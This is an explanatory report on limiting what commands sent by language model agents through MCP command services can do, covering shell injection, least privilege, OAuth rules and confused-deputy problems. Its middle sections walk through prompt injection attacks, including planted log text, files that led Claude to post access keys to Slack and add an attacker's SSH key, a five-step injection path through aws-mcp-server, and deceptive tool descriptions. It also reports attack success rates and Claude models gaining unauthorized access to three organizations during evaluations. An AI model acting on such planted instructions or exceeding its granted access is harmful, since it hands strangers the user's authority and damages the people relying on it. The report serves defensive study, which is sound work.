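# Limiting what commands sent by language model agents can do

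## Agents, command services and the older rules for delegated commands

A language model agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions and carry them out through tools. Some agents can run operating-system commands, the typed instructions that system administrators use to search files, install software or restart a web server. Often a second program, called a command service, runs the commands for the agent, either on the same machine or on a remote one. The agent sends the service a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the service runs the command and returns the output.

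An agent reads much text that its user did not write, such as web pages, emails, source code and log files. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text there that the model follows as an instruction, which can lead the agent to request a harmful command. The request travels over the same encrypted connection as any other and carries the same valid credentials, because it does come from the user's agent. Channel security, meaning encryption and proof of who is at each end, therefore does not prevent the attack. Since late 2024, developers and researchers have added controls on the commands themselves: lists of what may run, human approval, sandboxes in which the operating system limits what a process can reach, machine-readable permission policies and, in late 2026, ways to ensure that the command that runs is exactly the one that passed the check. Much of this work reuses ideas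 from the 1970s and 1980s about programs that act on someone else's behalf.

### From a question to a process

Suppose an administrator asks a maintenance agent how full the disk on a web server is. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that the agent's program runs. The program first assembles a message list containing a system prompt (standing instructions, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools) and the user's question. It sends the list to the model and appends whatever the model returns. If the model returns a tool call, the program extracts the tool's name and arguments, calls the tool and appends the result too. It then sends the longer list back to the model and repeats the cycle until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a maximum number of steps.

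For the disk question, the model might return a call to a tool named `run_command` with the argument `df -h`, a Unix command that reports free disk space. Many agents send such calls in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools. With some routine metadata left out, the message looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
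  "params": {
    "name": "run_command",
    "arguments": { "command": "df -h" }
  }
}
```

The command service receives this message and decides whether to act on it. The command gate is the check that allows a proposed command, refuses it or refers it to a person. Some services have an elaborate gate and some have none. If the command passes, the service asks the operating system to start a process, which is a running copy of the program `df`. The process looks up disk usage, writes a few lines of text and exits. The service sends those lines back in a result message, and the agent's program appends the result to the message list. The model then uses it to write a sentence for the administrator. The model produces only text, which ordinary programs turn into a running process.

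On Unix-like systems, every process runs under an account, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses that account to decide which files the process may open and which other processes it may stop. A new process normally inherits the account of the program that started it, which here is the command service. The kernel's decision does not depend on who requested the command or why.

The choice of account limits the damage a command can do directly. A destructive command mostly fails under a dedicated account that may only read log files. The same command can reach the administrator's documents and saved passwords under the administrator's personal account, and the whole machine under root, the account with unrestricted rights. *CWE-78*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, states that excess privileges increase the damage from hostile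 commands, and that the activity may appear to come from the application or its owner. The damage can also spread further than the account's permissions suggest, because an account that can read a file can usually send its contents over the network, and a saved key may give access to other machines. Some installation instructions also grant more access than the user realises. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes launch settings that expose the host's entire file system to a service running in a container, a packaged environment that people install partly for its isolation.

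### Hosts, clients, servers and transports

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. Zhao and colleagues put the number of publicly available MCP servers at more than 16,000 in August 2025. By May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), called MCP the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. A command service is one kind of MCP server, and other kinds look up the weather or query a database.

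The Model Context Protocol has three roles. The host is the application that the person uses. It holds the conversation, manages the connection to the model and handles the user's consent. The host runs one or more clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. The server offers tools. By design, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server gets only the context it needs. A command service that receives `df -h` therefore gets the command and the caller's credentials, but not the administrator's question or anything the model read before issuing the command.

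An MCP client sends `tools/list` to ask which tools a server offers, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The client sends `tools/call` to invoke a tool. MCP prescribes no tool for running commands, so each server's developer decides whether to offer one and what arguments it takes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the context. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but does not require this. Servers must validate their inputs, but if a tool's only argument is a string of command text, nearly any command satisfies the schema.

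The messages travel over one of two standard transports and mean the same thing on both, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines the local transport, in which the client starts the server as a child process and the two exchange lines of text over the child's standard input and output. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) defines the remote transport, in which the server is an independent process that can serve many clients, and each message from a client is a separate HTTP request, the kind a browser sends to a website. An HTTP server can also run on the user's own machine, in which case it should accept connections only from that machine. The protocol recommends but does not require authentication for HTTP connections.

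The transport affects which account a server runs under. A local server that the host starts as a child process runs by default under the user's account and can reach all of that user's files. Zhao and colleagues add that most hosts start every registered server at each launch without asking. A remote server runs under an account its operator chooses, which can be one with limited permissions.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made each request self-contained. Earlier versions opened a session with a handshake. According to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request now carries its own protocol version and client details, and the HTTP headers repeat the method and the tool's name so that a gateway between client and server can authorize a call without opening the message body. This helps less with command services than with most tools,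 because the tool name in the header is `run_command` whether the body contains a disk query or a command to erase the disk. A gateway can distinguish the two from the headers only if the server's author has marked the command argument to be copied into a header as well.

### Shell text and argument lists

The command service can start `df -h` in two ways. It can hand the whole line to a shell, such as Bash, which is a program that interprets typed commands. The shell splits the line into words, fills in wildcards and variables, and looks for special characters that join several commands or send output to a file. It then starts the program or programs named in the resulting line. The service can also skip the shell and give the operating system a program and a list of arguments, here `df` and `-h`. The program then receives each argument unchanged.

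If a service pastes the folder name "annual report" after `mkdir`, the command that creates folders, and hands the line to a shell, the command creates two folders, "annual" and "report". If the service instead uses an argument list whose second item is the whole name, the command creates one folder. The space does no harm here, but some other characters have special meanings in a shell, and data that contains them can turn one command into two.

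Security specialists call this OS command injection. MITRE defines it as building a command partly or wholly from outside input without neutralizing the special elements in that input. It distinguishes programs that are meant to run one fixed command, with outside input as an argument, from programs that let outside input select the entire command. For a fixed command, the long-standing, dependable remedy is to call a function that takes a list of arguments instead of one that takes a single string. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI repeated this advice to software makers in July 2024. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* gives the example of a Python program that creates a folder with a name the user supplies. The program should use Python's built-in function for creating folders instead of running a command. Where no built-in function exists, it should pass the program and its arguments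 as separate items. Manufacturers can set up automatic rules to reject code that does otherwise.

The weakness persists nonetheless. It ranked first, with 20 cases, in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), which covers the weaknesses behind vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It had ranked third the year before. It also ranked ninth in MITRE's broader 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, according to *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2025).

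All of this advice assumes that a trusted programmer wrote the command and that a stranger supplies at most a value within it. MITRE treats letting outside input select the whole command as a mistake that gives an untrusted party access the programmer never intended. A general command service is designed to accept whole commands from outside. The model writes the command while the agent is running, and what it has already read can influence the command. If the result is the command a stranger wanted, quoting its arguments carefully doesn't help.

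Argument lists are still useful because a command gate can check one program and its arguments much more easily than it can predict how a shell will interpret a line of text. But some programs treat their arguments as further instructions, and an argument list can also start a shell. The NSA's 2026 guidance reports that some MCP implementations let hostile input reach the point of execution without suitable constraints, and it classifies the resulting vulnerabilities as command injection and closely related types.

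### A stranger's text in the log

Now the administrator asks the same maintenance agent why the web server is slow. A sensible agent would check the machine's load and then the recent lines of the access log, the file where the server records each visit. Every line includes text sent by the visitor's software, such as the address it requested and, in most configurations, the name it reported, so anyone on the internet can write to this file by visiting the site. Some days earlier, a stranger used this to insert text that looks like advice to maintenance software and recommends a certain command to fix slow responses.

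The command service returns the log lines as an ordinary successful result, and the agent's program appends them to the message list, below the administrator's question. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context in this way. If the model follows the planted advice, as models have in several experiments, it requests the stranger's command in its next tool call.

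The command service receives this call in much the same form as the disk query. It comes from the same client, under the same login, for the same tool, and the process it starts will run under the same account. The service receives neither the log text that the model read nor the administrator's question. The text of the command is not enough to identify sabotage either, because legitimate repairs to a slow server also involve deleting old files, stopping processes and changing settings. A good repair differs from sabotage mostly in whether the command's effect, meaning what it changes, reads or sends when it runs, matches what the administrator wanted.

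### Least privilege and complete mediation

The standard vocabulary for this kind of problem comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They call an entity to which a system grants rights a principal, and they treat the principal as the unit of accountability. Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorizing means granting a principal access to certain information, though the term now covers any decision about what a caller may do.

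Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles come up constantly in work on agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a limit on the damage from accidents and errors, so it does not depend on anyone's good intentions. It carries over well to agents, because an agent misled by planted text can do the same damage as a program with a serious error. To apply the principle, however, somebody has to know the job in advance. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so its privileges can match its job. An agent told to "find out why the server is slow" might need to read almost anything on the machine, and might need to change it to fix the fault.

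Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They describe a guard at a door who compares something they know with something the visitor holds, such as a password. A command service can make this check on every request from an agent, and the credentials will be valid each time. But the check assumes that whoever sends a request is also the one who wants it carried out. That assumption fails in the web server example, where the administrator's agent sends a command that a stranger wants run.

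A third principle for designing command lists is Saltzer and Schroeder's recommendation to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. If someone mistakenly leaves a command off a list of permitted commands (an allowlist), the system refuses it and a user soon complains, but a command mistakenly left off a list of forbidden ones (a denylist) may get through for years before anyone notices.

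Pirch and colleagues apply the same tradition by moving the boundary of trust. In their analogy, the model takes the place of the user in a classical operating system, an untrusted actor whose every action must be checked. The program around the model takes the place of the kernel, and tools correspond to the system calls through which ordinary programs request privileged operations. The analogy implies that the check belongs outside the model, in code the model cannot bypass. Instructions in the system prompt do not meet this standard, because only the model applies them and later text in the context can override them. None of the four agents they tested met it either, because all of them enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input.

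### Hardy's compiler

A program can pass every check and still use its permissions for the wrong person. The classic account, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics on its own use there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

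The compiler had one authority from the customer who ran it and another from the operators, and it could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused all files in other directories, customers could not write there when they had good reason to. Refusing the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files unprotected, including those the operators add later. Tymshare tried letting programs state which authority they were using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. By then, the rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators.

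Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and conveys the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to use the billing file would have no capability for it and so could not start the attack.

An agent with a command service fits the story closely. It holds the administrator's authority and reads a stranger's words, and the stranger benefits from that authority. The agent is harder to fix, though. Hardy's compiler received the file name as a separate input, so a better design could have tracked whose input it was. In the agent, the question and the log lines enter the model together, and the resulting command may draw on both, with no label showing who wrote which part. Capabilities still help, since an agent without a token for the billing records cannot access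 them whatever it reads. But when the task requires a powerful token, planted text can influence how the agent uses it.

### SSH keys and sudo rules for one command

System administrators have long used a blunter method, delegating a single command. SSH is the usual protocol for encrypted remote login, and each account on a server has a list of the keys that give access to it. In OpenSSH, the most common implementation, an administrator can attach a command to a key in that list. The server then runs that command for anyone who connects with the key, whatever they asked for. It keeps the original request only as data, which the attached command can use or ignore. Backups are a typical use. The backup machine holds a key that can only start the backup, provided the administrator has also switched off the connection's other features, such as forwarding network traffic.

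The `sudo` program does something similar within one machine. It lets a user run a program under another account, often root, if a rule in its configuration permits it. A rule can also specify arguments, which the user's command must then match. If the rule names only the program, the user can add any arguments, which may give them very wide powers if the program is versatile.

Neither method depends much on the caller being trustworthy. If a key can start only a backup, a thief or a misled agent can use it only to start a backup. Fixed commands therefore hold up better against prompt injection than methods that rely on recognising the caller. The maintenance agent could answer the disk question with a fixed command and never need a shell. However, the administrator has to write down the useful commands beforehand. This is hard for the slow server, because each step of a diagnosis depends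 on the result of the last one, and an administrator who keeps widening the rules to keep the agent useful will eventually allow a program that can start any other. A rule that lets a caller restart the web server also relies on the caller to do so only when a restart is needed, and neither `sudo` nor an SSH key counts the restarts.

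## Late 2024 to 2025: how an agent is led to send a harmful command

The shell and file tools that developers attached to language models after November 2024 let the caller compose the whole request, whereas an SSH key tied to one command leaves its caller almost nothing to decide. MCP made such tools easy to attach, because a user only had to copy a few lines into the host application's configuration file. Radosevich and Halloran report in *MCP Safety Audit* (2025) that four months after the protocol's release, users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred, or bookmarked, its main repository more than 27,000 times. By then, Anthropic was shipping a default set of servers with its Claude Desktop application. Song, Shen and colleagues report in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) that by June 2025 three popular directories of servers had over 7,000, 13,000 and 5,000 entries. Zhao and colleagues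 add that volunteers and small developers wrote the vast majority of servers, and that anyone could publish one.

A tool that only writes files can be about as powerful as one that runs commands. On a Unix-like machine, the shell runs the commands in a start-up file whenever the user opens a terminal. Another file lists the keys that allow remote login. An agent that can edit these files can arrange for commands to run later, or for a stranger to log in, without calling a shell tool.

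Apart from any approval prompt in the host application, the main protection in many of these early setups was the model's own refusal. Companies train their models to decline harmful requests, and some also run separate detectors that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These safeguards act before the tool call reaches the command service, so a service that relies on them has no check of its own.

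### Four routes to one tool call

Suppose a command service receives a call to delete a web server's backup folder. At least four things could have led to the call.

A malicious user, such as an employee with a grudge or someone who has taken over an employee's account, may write a request for a harmful command. In a prompt injection attack, the user is honest, but an outsider controls some of the material that the agent reads, such as a log line or a file in a code repository. A tool's author can also mislead the agent by putting instructions in the tool description that the host passes to the model. An agent may also send a harmful command without any attacker being involved. For example, an agent asked to free disk space may mistake the backup folder for a pile of old copies and delete it.

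All four routes can end in the same tool call with the same valid credentials. The command service receives nothing else, so it cannot tell the routes apart. The same call may also be sent because the administrator has moved the backups elsewhere and wants the old folder deleted. A service that refused every such call would block this ordinary request too.

The measures that might stop an agent from sending a harmful command depend on what leads it to do so. Training a model to refuse bad requests helps against a malicious user, and training it to ignore instructions in documents helps against planted text, but neither does much to prevent honest mistakes.

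### Requests typed by the user

In early 2025, Radosevich and Halloran of the US contractor Leidos connected two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, to standard MCP servers for their *MCP Safety Audit*. They asked the models to plant hostile code in the user's files, open the machine to remote control, and steal credentials.

In one pair of trials, Claude was asked to add a line to the shell's start-up file that would have let outsiders run commands on the machine. When the line was disguised with a numerical encoding, Claude decoded it, explained that it was a back door and refused. When the same kind of line was in plain text, Claude mentioned that it could expose the system and then added it. Llama followed its safety training even less consistently. It carried out requests for all three kinds of harm and refused only when the request openly stated a hostile purpose,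 which a real attacker has little reason to do.

The audit is good evidence that refusal was inconsistent, but it is weak evidence about rates, because it consists of individual conversations and Radosevich and Halloran did not measure how often each wording succeeded. They concede that the direct version of the attack needs someone at the user's keyboard, which makes it a modest threat outside shared offices. Their more useful point is that a developer who had tried only the disguised request would have seen a careful refusal and concluded that the setup was safe. They recommended restricting what the server can do, in addition to relying on the model, and built a scanner in which several agents probe a server's tools and suggest remedies. For the remote-login problem, the scanner recommended strict file permissions.

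Companies have since begun to measure refusal routinely. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on tests of a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The testers gave the model the standard tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran 61 malicious and 61 permitted security-related prompts ten times each. Without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. The slightly older Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%.

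Improving one of these two numbers tends to worsen the other, because the same network scan can serve an attacker or a system administrator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model had the highest rate of helping with legitimate security work among the models compared, and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. A command service whose only protection is the model's refusal would have let through about one in ten of the malicious requests in the Mythos 5.1 test. Many of these, such as requests to write malware, would do their damage somewhere other than on the machine running the service.

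### Planted text

The second half of the *MCP Safety Audit* tested attacks in which the user was not hostile. Radosevich and Halloran prepared a file that appeared to be about MCP but contained instructions for an agent, and assumed that it would reach the victim's computer among other public material. The user then built a searchable database from local files, asked Claude to look up entries on MCP, and told it to act on what it found. In one trial, Claude searched the machine for access keys to two AI services and posted them to a company-wide Slack channel. In another, it added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in remotely. The user's instruction to act on the results made these attacks easier because it gave the retrieved text some authority, though a user who gives that instruction presumably expects Claude to act on the user's own notes.

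A flaw published the same spring shows how planted text can reach a service that the attacker cannot contact. Researchers at the security company Snyk found that `aws-mcp-server`, a community-written MCP server that runs commands for managing Amazon's cloud services, was vulnerable to command injection. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, dates the public record to 28 May 2025 and lists all versions before 1.3.0 as affected. NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives Snyk's severity score of 9.4 out of 10 (critical). The score is based on an attacker being able to exploit the flaw over a network if a user takes some action.

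That may look odd for a program that often runs on a developer's own laptop and accepts no connections from outside. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, set out the path:

1. The attacker puts instructions into a file in a code repository.
2. A developer who uses that repository refers to the file in a conversation with a coding assistant, which loads its text into the model's context.
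3. The developer asks for something harmless, such as a list of the company's storage folders on Amazon's cloud.
4. The model writes a tool call for the harmless command and, following the planted text, attaches a second command to it.
5. The server, running under the developer's account, passes the line on without separating the two, and both run.

The developer's own assistant sends the attacker's request to the server, acting as Hardy's confused deputy. Because the attacker never contacts the server directly, keeping the server off the network does not prevent this attack, though it is sensible for other reasons.

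The server let an argument become a second command, which can be prevented by changing how it builds commands. That fix would not stop the model from following a stranger's instructions, as it did here. The stranger could instead plant instructions to send a single, well-formed Amazon command that deletes data, and the server would run it because it is built to run such commands. The damage would then depend on which cloud resources the developer's stored credentials can reach.

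Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested a similar arrangement. They built a ticket-selling site whose chat assistant could fetch web addresses. On the same machine they placed an administrative interface that accepted only local connections, so the assistant could reach it but outsiders could not. In one scenario, the attacker left a review containing hidden instructions, which the assistant read when a customer asked about the event. Susceptibility varied substantially across seven models. They attribute the vulnerability to the application's design and an attack's likelihood of success largely to the model, which seems fair.

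### GrantBox and its success rates

Demonstrations like these don't show how often an attack works. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrantBox, a test environment for measuring this with real tools instead of the simplified stand-ins used in earlier tests. GrantBox connects agents to ten MCP servers that together provide 122 tools for cloud infrastructure, databases, email, local files and code repositories. The servers run in a container that testers can reset after each attack.

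A language model wrote the test cases. For each of the 100 benign tasks, it received two to five randomly chosen servers, checked that they could plausibly serve one request, and wrote the request. These tasks needed an average of 5.67 tools each. For each of the 50 hijacking cases, it used at most two servers and gave a plausible reason for the hostile instruction. Of these cases, 36% were meant to steal data and 24% to disrupt infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues then ran every benign task with five randomly chosen attacks hidden in the material the agent read, for a total of 500 trials per model in each of two modes. In the step-by-step mode, the agent picks each tool after seeing the last result. In the plan-first mode, it writes a complete plan and then follows it.

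| Model | Attacks that succeeded, step by step | Attacks that succeeded, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average was 84.80%. Planning first helped three of the four models, presumably because an instruction that arrives halfway through doesn't fit the existing plan. The drawback, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that an agent that sticks to its plan copes badly with tasks that bring surprises. Diagnosing the slow web server is one such task.

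In the plan-first mode, the models often asked for confirmation before doing something irreversible, but 68% to 83% of the attacks on infrastructure still succeeded. Quieter sabotage, such as marking unfinished work as complete, mostly got through. These rates come from carefully written attacks on models with no added defences, so they are closer to a worst case than to what an average agent encounters. The four models are also no longer the newest.

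### Misleading tool descriptions

Planted text in a file affects an agent only if the agent opens the file, but a tool description is in the model's context from the start of every conversation in which the tool is available, even if the user never needs it.

Song and colleagues point out that the host application often shows the user a short summary of a tool's description but gives the model the full text. A dishonest author can therefore start with an accurate account of what the tool does and add instructions that the user never sees. The description can also include instructions about someone else's tools. For example, a supposed weather server might supply directions for using the command tool that lead the model to send a harmful call to a legitimate command service. The author can also change a harmless description after the user installs the server, because some launch settings download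 a fresh copy each time it starts.

Song and colleagues built three kinds of attack and ran each 30 times against five leading models. On average, about 66% of the attempts succeeded, and the models typically refused less than 23% of the time. They also uploaded a test server, with its harmful parts removed, to three widely used directories, and all three accepted it. Twenty volunteers then looked through a simulated directory in which four of the twelve servers were malicious, and they consistently had trouble identifying those four.

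Zhao and colleagues reached a similar view from the attacker's side. They divided attacks by malicious servers into twelve categories, including attacks through tool descriptions, and found that an attacker could produce such servers in large numbers at almost no cost. Existing scanners did not detect them adequately. A misleading name alone can be enough, for example when a server calls itself the official one for a payment company and the model prefers it to the genuine server. Success depended on the host application and the user's attention as well as on the model, so host developers can reduce the risk somewhat, for example by showing users the full tool descriptions.

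### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also choose a harmful command while trying to do what its user asked. No attacker is involved in this case, so a filter has no hostile instruction to find. Companies have begun to train models to avoid such errors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits set for it. Models have still caused real harm during tests without an outside attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

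### How far better-trained models help

There is a serious argument for putting most of the effort into the model. It receives both the administrator's question and the stranger's text in the log, while a check in the command service receives only the command, so the model is best placed to detect a command that does not fit the task. Better training also does not inconvenience the user, whereas every external restriction will eventually block something useful.

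The results have also improved quickly. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking models, maintains a benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The version in the September 2026 system card contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen because they had worked against several models. Anthropic reports that attackers of Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time when given one attempt and 1.0% of the time when given 15. In coding tasks, the closest match to a command service, they succeeded 0.3% of the time when given 15 attempts. Anthropic's filters diverted roughly half of those coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but across the benchmark the attacks had about the same low success rate against both models.

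Other Claude models have improved too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a zero success rate for prompt injections against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test it reported, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes a similar gain in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic announced the newest model in the line, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

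However, a fixed set of attacks overstates the robustness of a model that its makers have hardened since the attacks were written. The same system card therefore includes a test with an adaptive attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also repeated the test with its injection probes switched on. These detectors inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them.

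| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Attacks on the model with the best score on the fixed benchmark succeeded in about three quarters of the coding scenarios, and in nearly half of them with the probes on. Some tasks also seem to be much easier to attack than others. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had been equally likely to succeed, at 9.26%, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have produced at least one success in each of the 40 scenarios, but in nine of them every attempt failed. An average hides this variation from anyone deciding whether a particular task is safe.

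Anthropic notes that the test is deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the target's exact setup, and repeated failures may give them away, which is a good reason not to read 31 out of 40 as a forecast. But some attackers can make many attempts with little effort. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, each of which an agent will summarize. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 63% when *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 1,000. Identical emails to identical models will tend to succeed or fail together, which makes at least one success less likely, so 63% is an upper bound for that value of *p*. Even a much smaller chance is worrying if a single success can erase a company's backups.

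The results also depend heavily on the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

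The operator of a command service often doesn't choose the model that calls it, and MCP works with any model. On the benchmark where 1.0% of attackers got past Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts, 9.2% got past the strongest competitor from another company, and between 24% and 53% got past most competitors. A remote service open to a whole organization may receive calls from several of these models, with nothing trustworthy in the request to show which one wrote it.

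For these reasons, a low failure rate is a poor substitute for a limit on the damage. The expected loss from an attack is roughly the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the harm it does, and training reduces only the chance. An operating-system account that cannot write to the backup folder reduces the harm by the same amount whether the cause is a malicious user, a planted log line, a misleading tool description or an honest mistake. This restriction also keeps working when a new attack appears or a user switches to a weaker model. Better models are still worth having, because a model that has read the administrator's question can sometimes distinguish a needed restart of the web server from a malicious one, which no account setting can do.

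## 2025 and 2026: what encryption, login and tokens protect

Running commands under an account that cannot write to the backup folder protects that folder from every caller, but a remote command service also needs to control who may call it. It usually does this with encryption, authentication and authorization. MCP's first version had no login rules. Later versions added detailed ones, but in July 2026 a researcher could still find hundreds of tools on the public internet that offered to run shell commands for anyone.

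### Five versions of the login rules

The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), stated that authentication and authorization were not yet part of the core protocol. Clients and servers could agree on their own arrangements. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this gap to the fact that MCP began as a way to connect programs on a single machine.

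The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account, such as permission to read a calendar, without giving it the password. Authorization was optional. HTTP servers that offered it were supposed to follow the OAuth rules, while local stdio servers were supposed to take any credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. In the revision's worked example, the MCP server also handled the login, so the developer of a small tool might have had to build a login system too.

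In June 2025 a further revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), separated the jobs of issuing and checking tokens. An authorization server, which can be a company's existing login service, issues the tokens, and the MCP server only checks them. The revision also required clients to state which MCP server a token is for, and servers to reject tokens meant for any other server.

The November 2025 changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025) let a client start with few permissions and ask for more when an operation needs them. They also let a client identify itself by publishing a description of itself at a web address, instead of registering with each authorization server.

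Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the fifth version in July 2026. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must now check which authorization server a login response came from, if the response names one, and must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. The revision also deprecated open registration, which lets any client automatically sign up with an authorization server. In September, WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, described this revision as still current.

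The rules became much stricter for servers that have a login, but no version required a server to have one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still describes authorization as optional.

### From a login to a token

Suppose the command service runs on a remote machine, and the administrator connects the maintenance agent to it for the first time. Under the July 2026 rules, the connection works like this:

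1. The agent's client sends a request without credentials. The service refuses it and points to a document that names the authorization server it trusts.
2. The client identifies itself to that authorization server and opens a login page in the administrator's browser. Along with this request it sends the permissions it wants, the address of the command service, and a scrambled form of a random secret that it has just created.
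3. The administrator logs in, reads what the client is asking for and approves it.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and includes the original secret as proof that it started the login. Someone who intercepted the code could not make this exchange, because the scrambled form does not reveal the secret.
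6. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the command service.

The password goes only to the authorization server, not to the agent or the command service. Anyone who holds a copy of the token can use it. This is one reason to encrypt the connection, since otherwise anyone along the route could copy the token and send commands with it. The June 2025 revision also recommended short-lived tokens, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

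Before it acts on a request, the service must check that the token is genuine and has not expired. It must also confirm that the authorization server issued the token for this service, which is called an audience check. Suppose a company uses one authorization server for its calendar tool and its command service. Without an audience check, a dishonest operator of the calendar tool could run commands with the tokens that users send to the tool. Model Context Protocol (2025) gives a similar reason for making clients name the target server, which is to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. A server also must not forward a client's token to another service, and must obtain a separate token if it needs that service.

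Each service defines its own named permissions, called scopes, such as `files:read`. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the service should refuse it and list the missing scopes, and the client can then ask the administrator to approve them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with low-risk scopes for reading and discovery. Its list of common mistakes includes using catch-all scopes and having the server rely on a token's scopes without further checks.

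This advice is hard to follow for a general command service. A file service can easily have separate scopes for reading and writing because they are separate operations. A service whose only tool is `run_command` has one operation, so its natural scope covers every command, whatever the developer names it. An administrator who approves that scope to allow a disk query also allows commands that erase the disk.

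### Servers that ask for no credentials

Zhou and colleagues measured how many remote MCP servers require credentials. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that responded like an MCP server. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that all but one were MCP servers.

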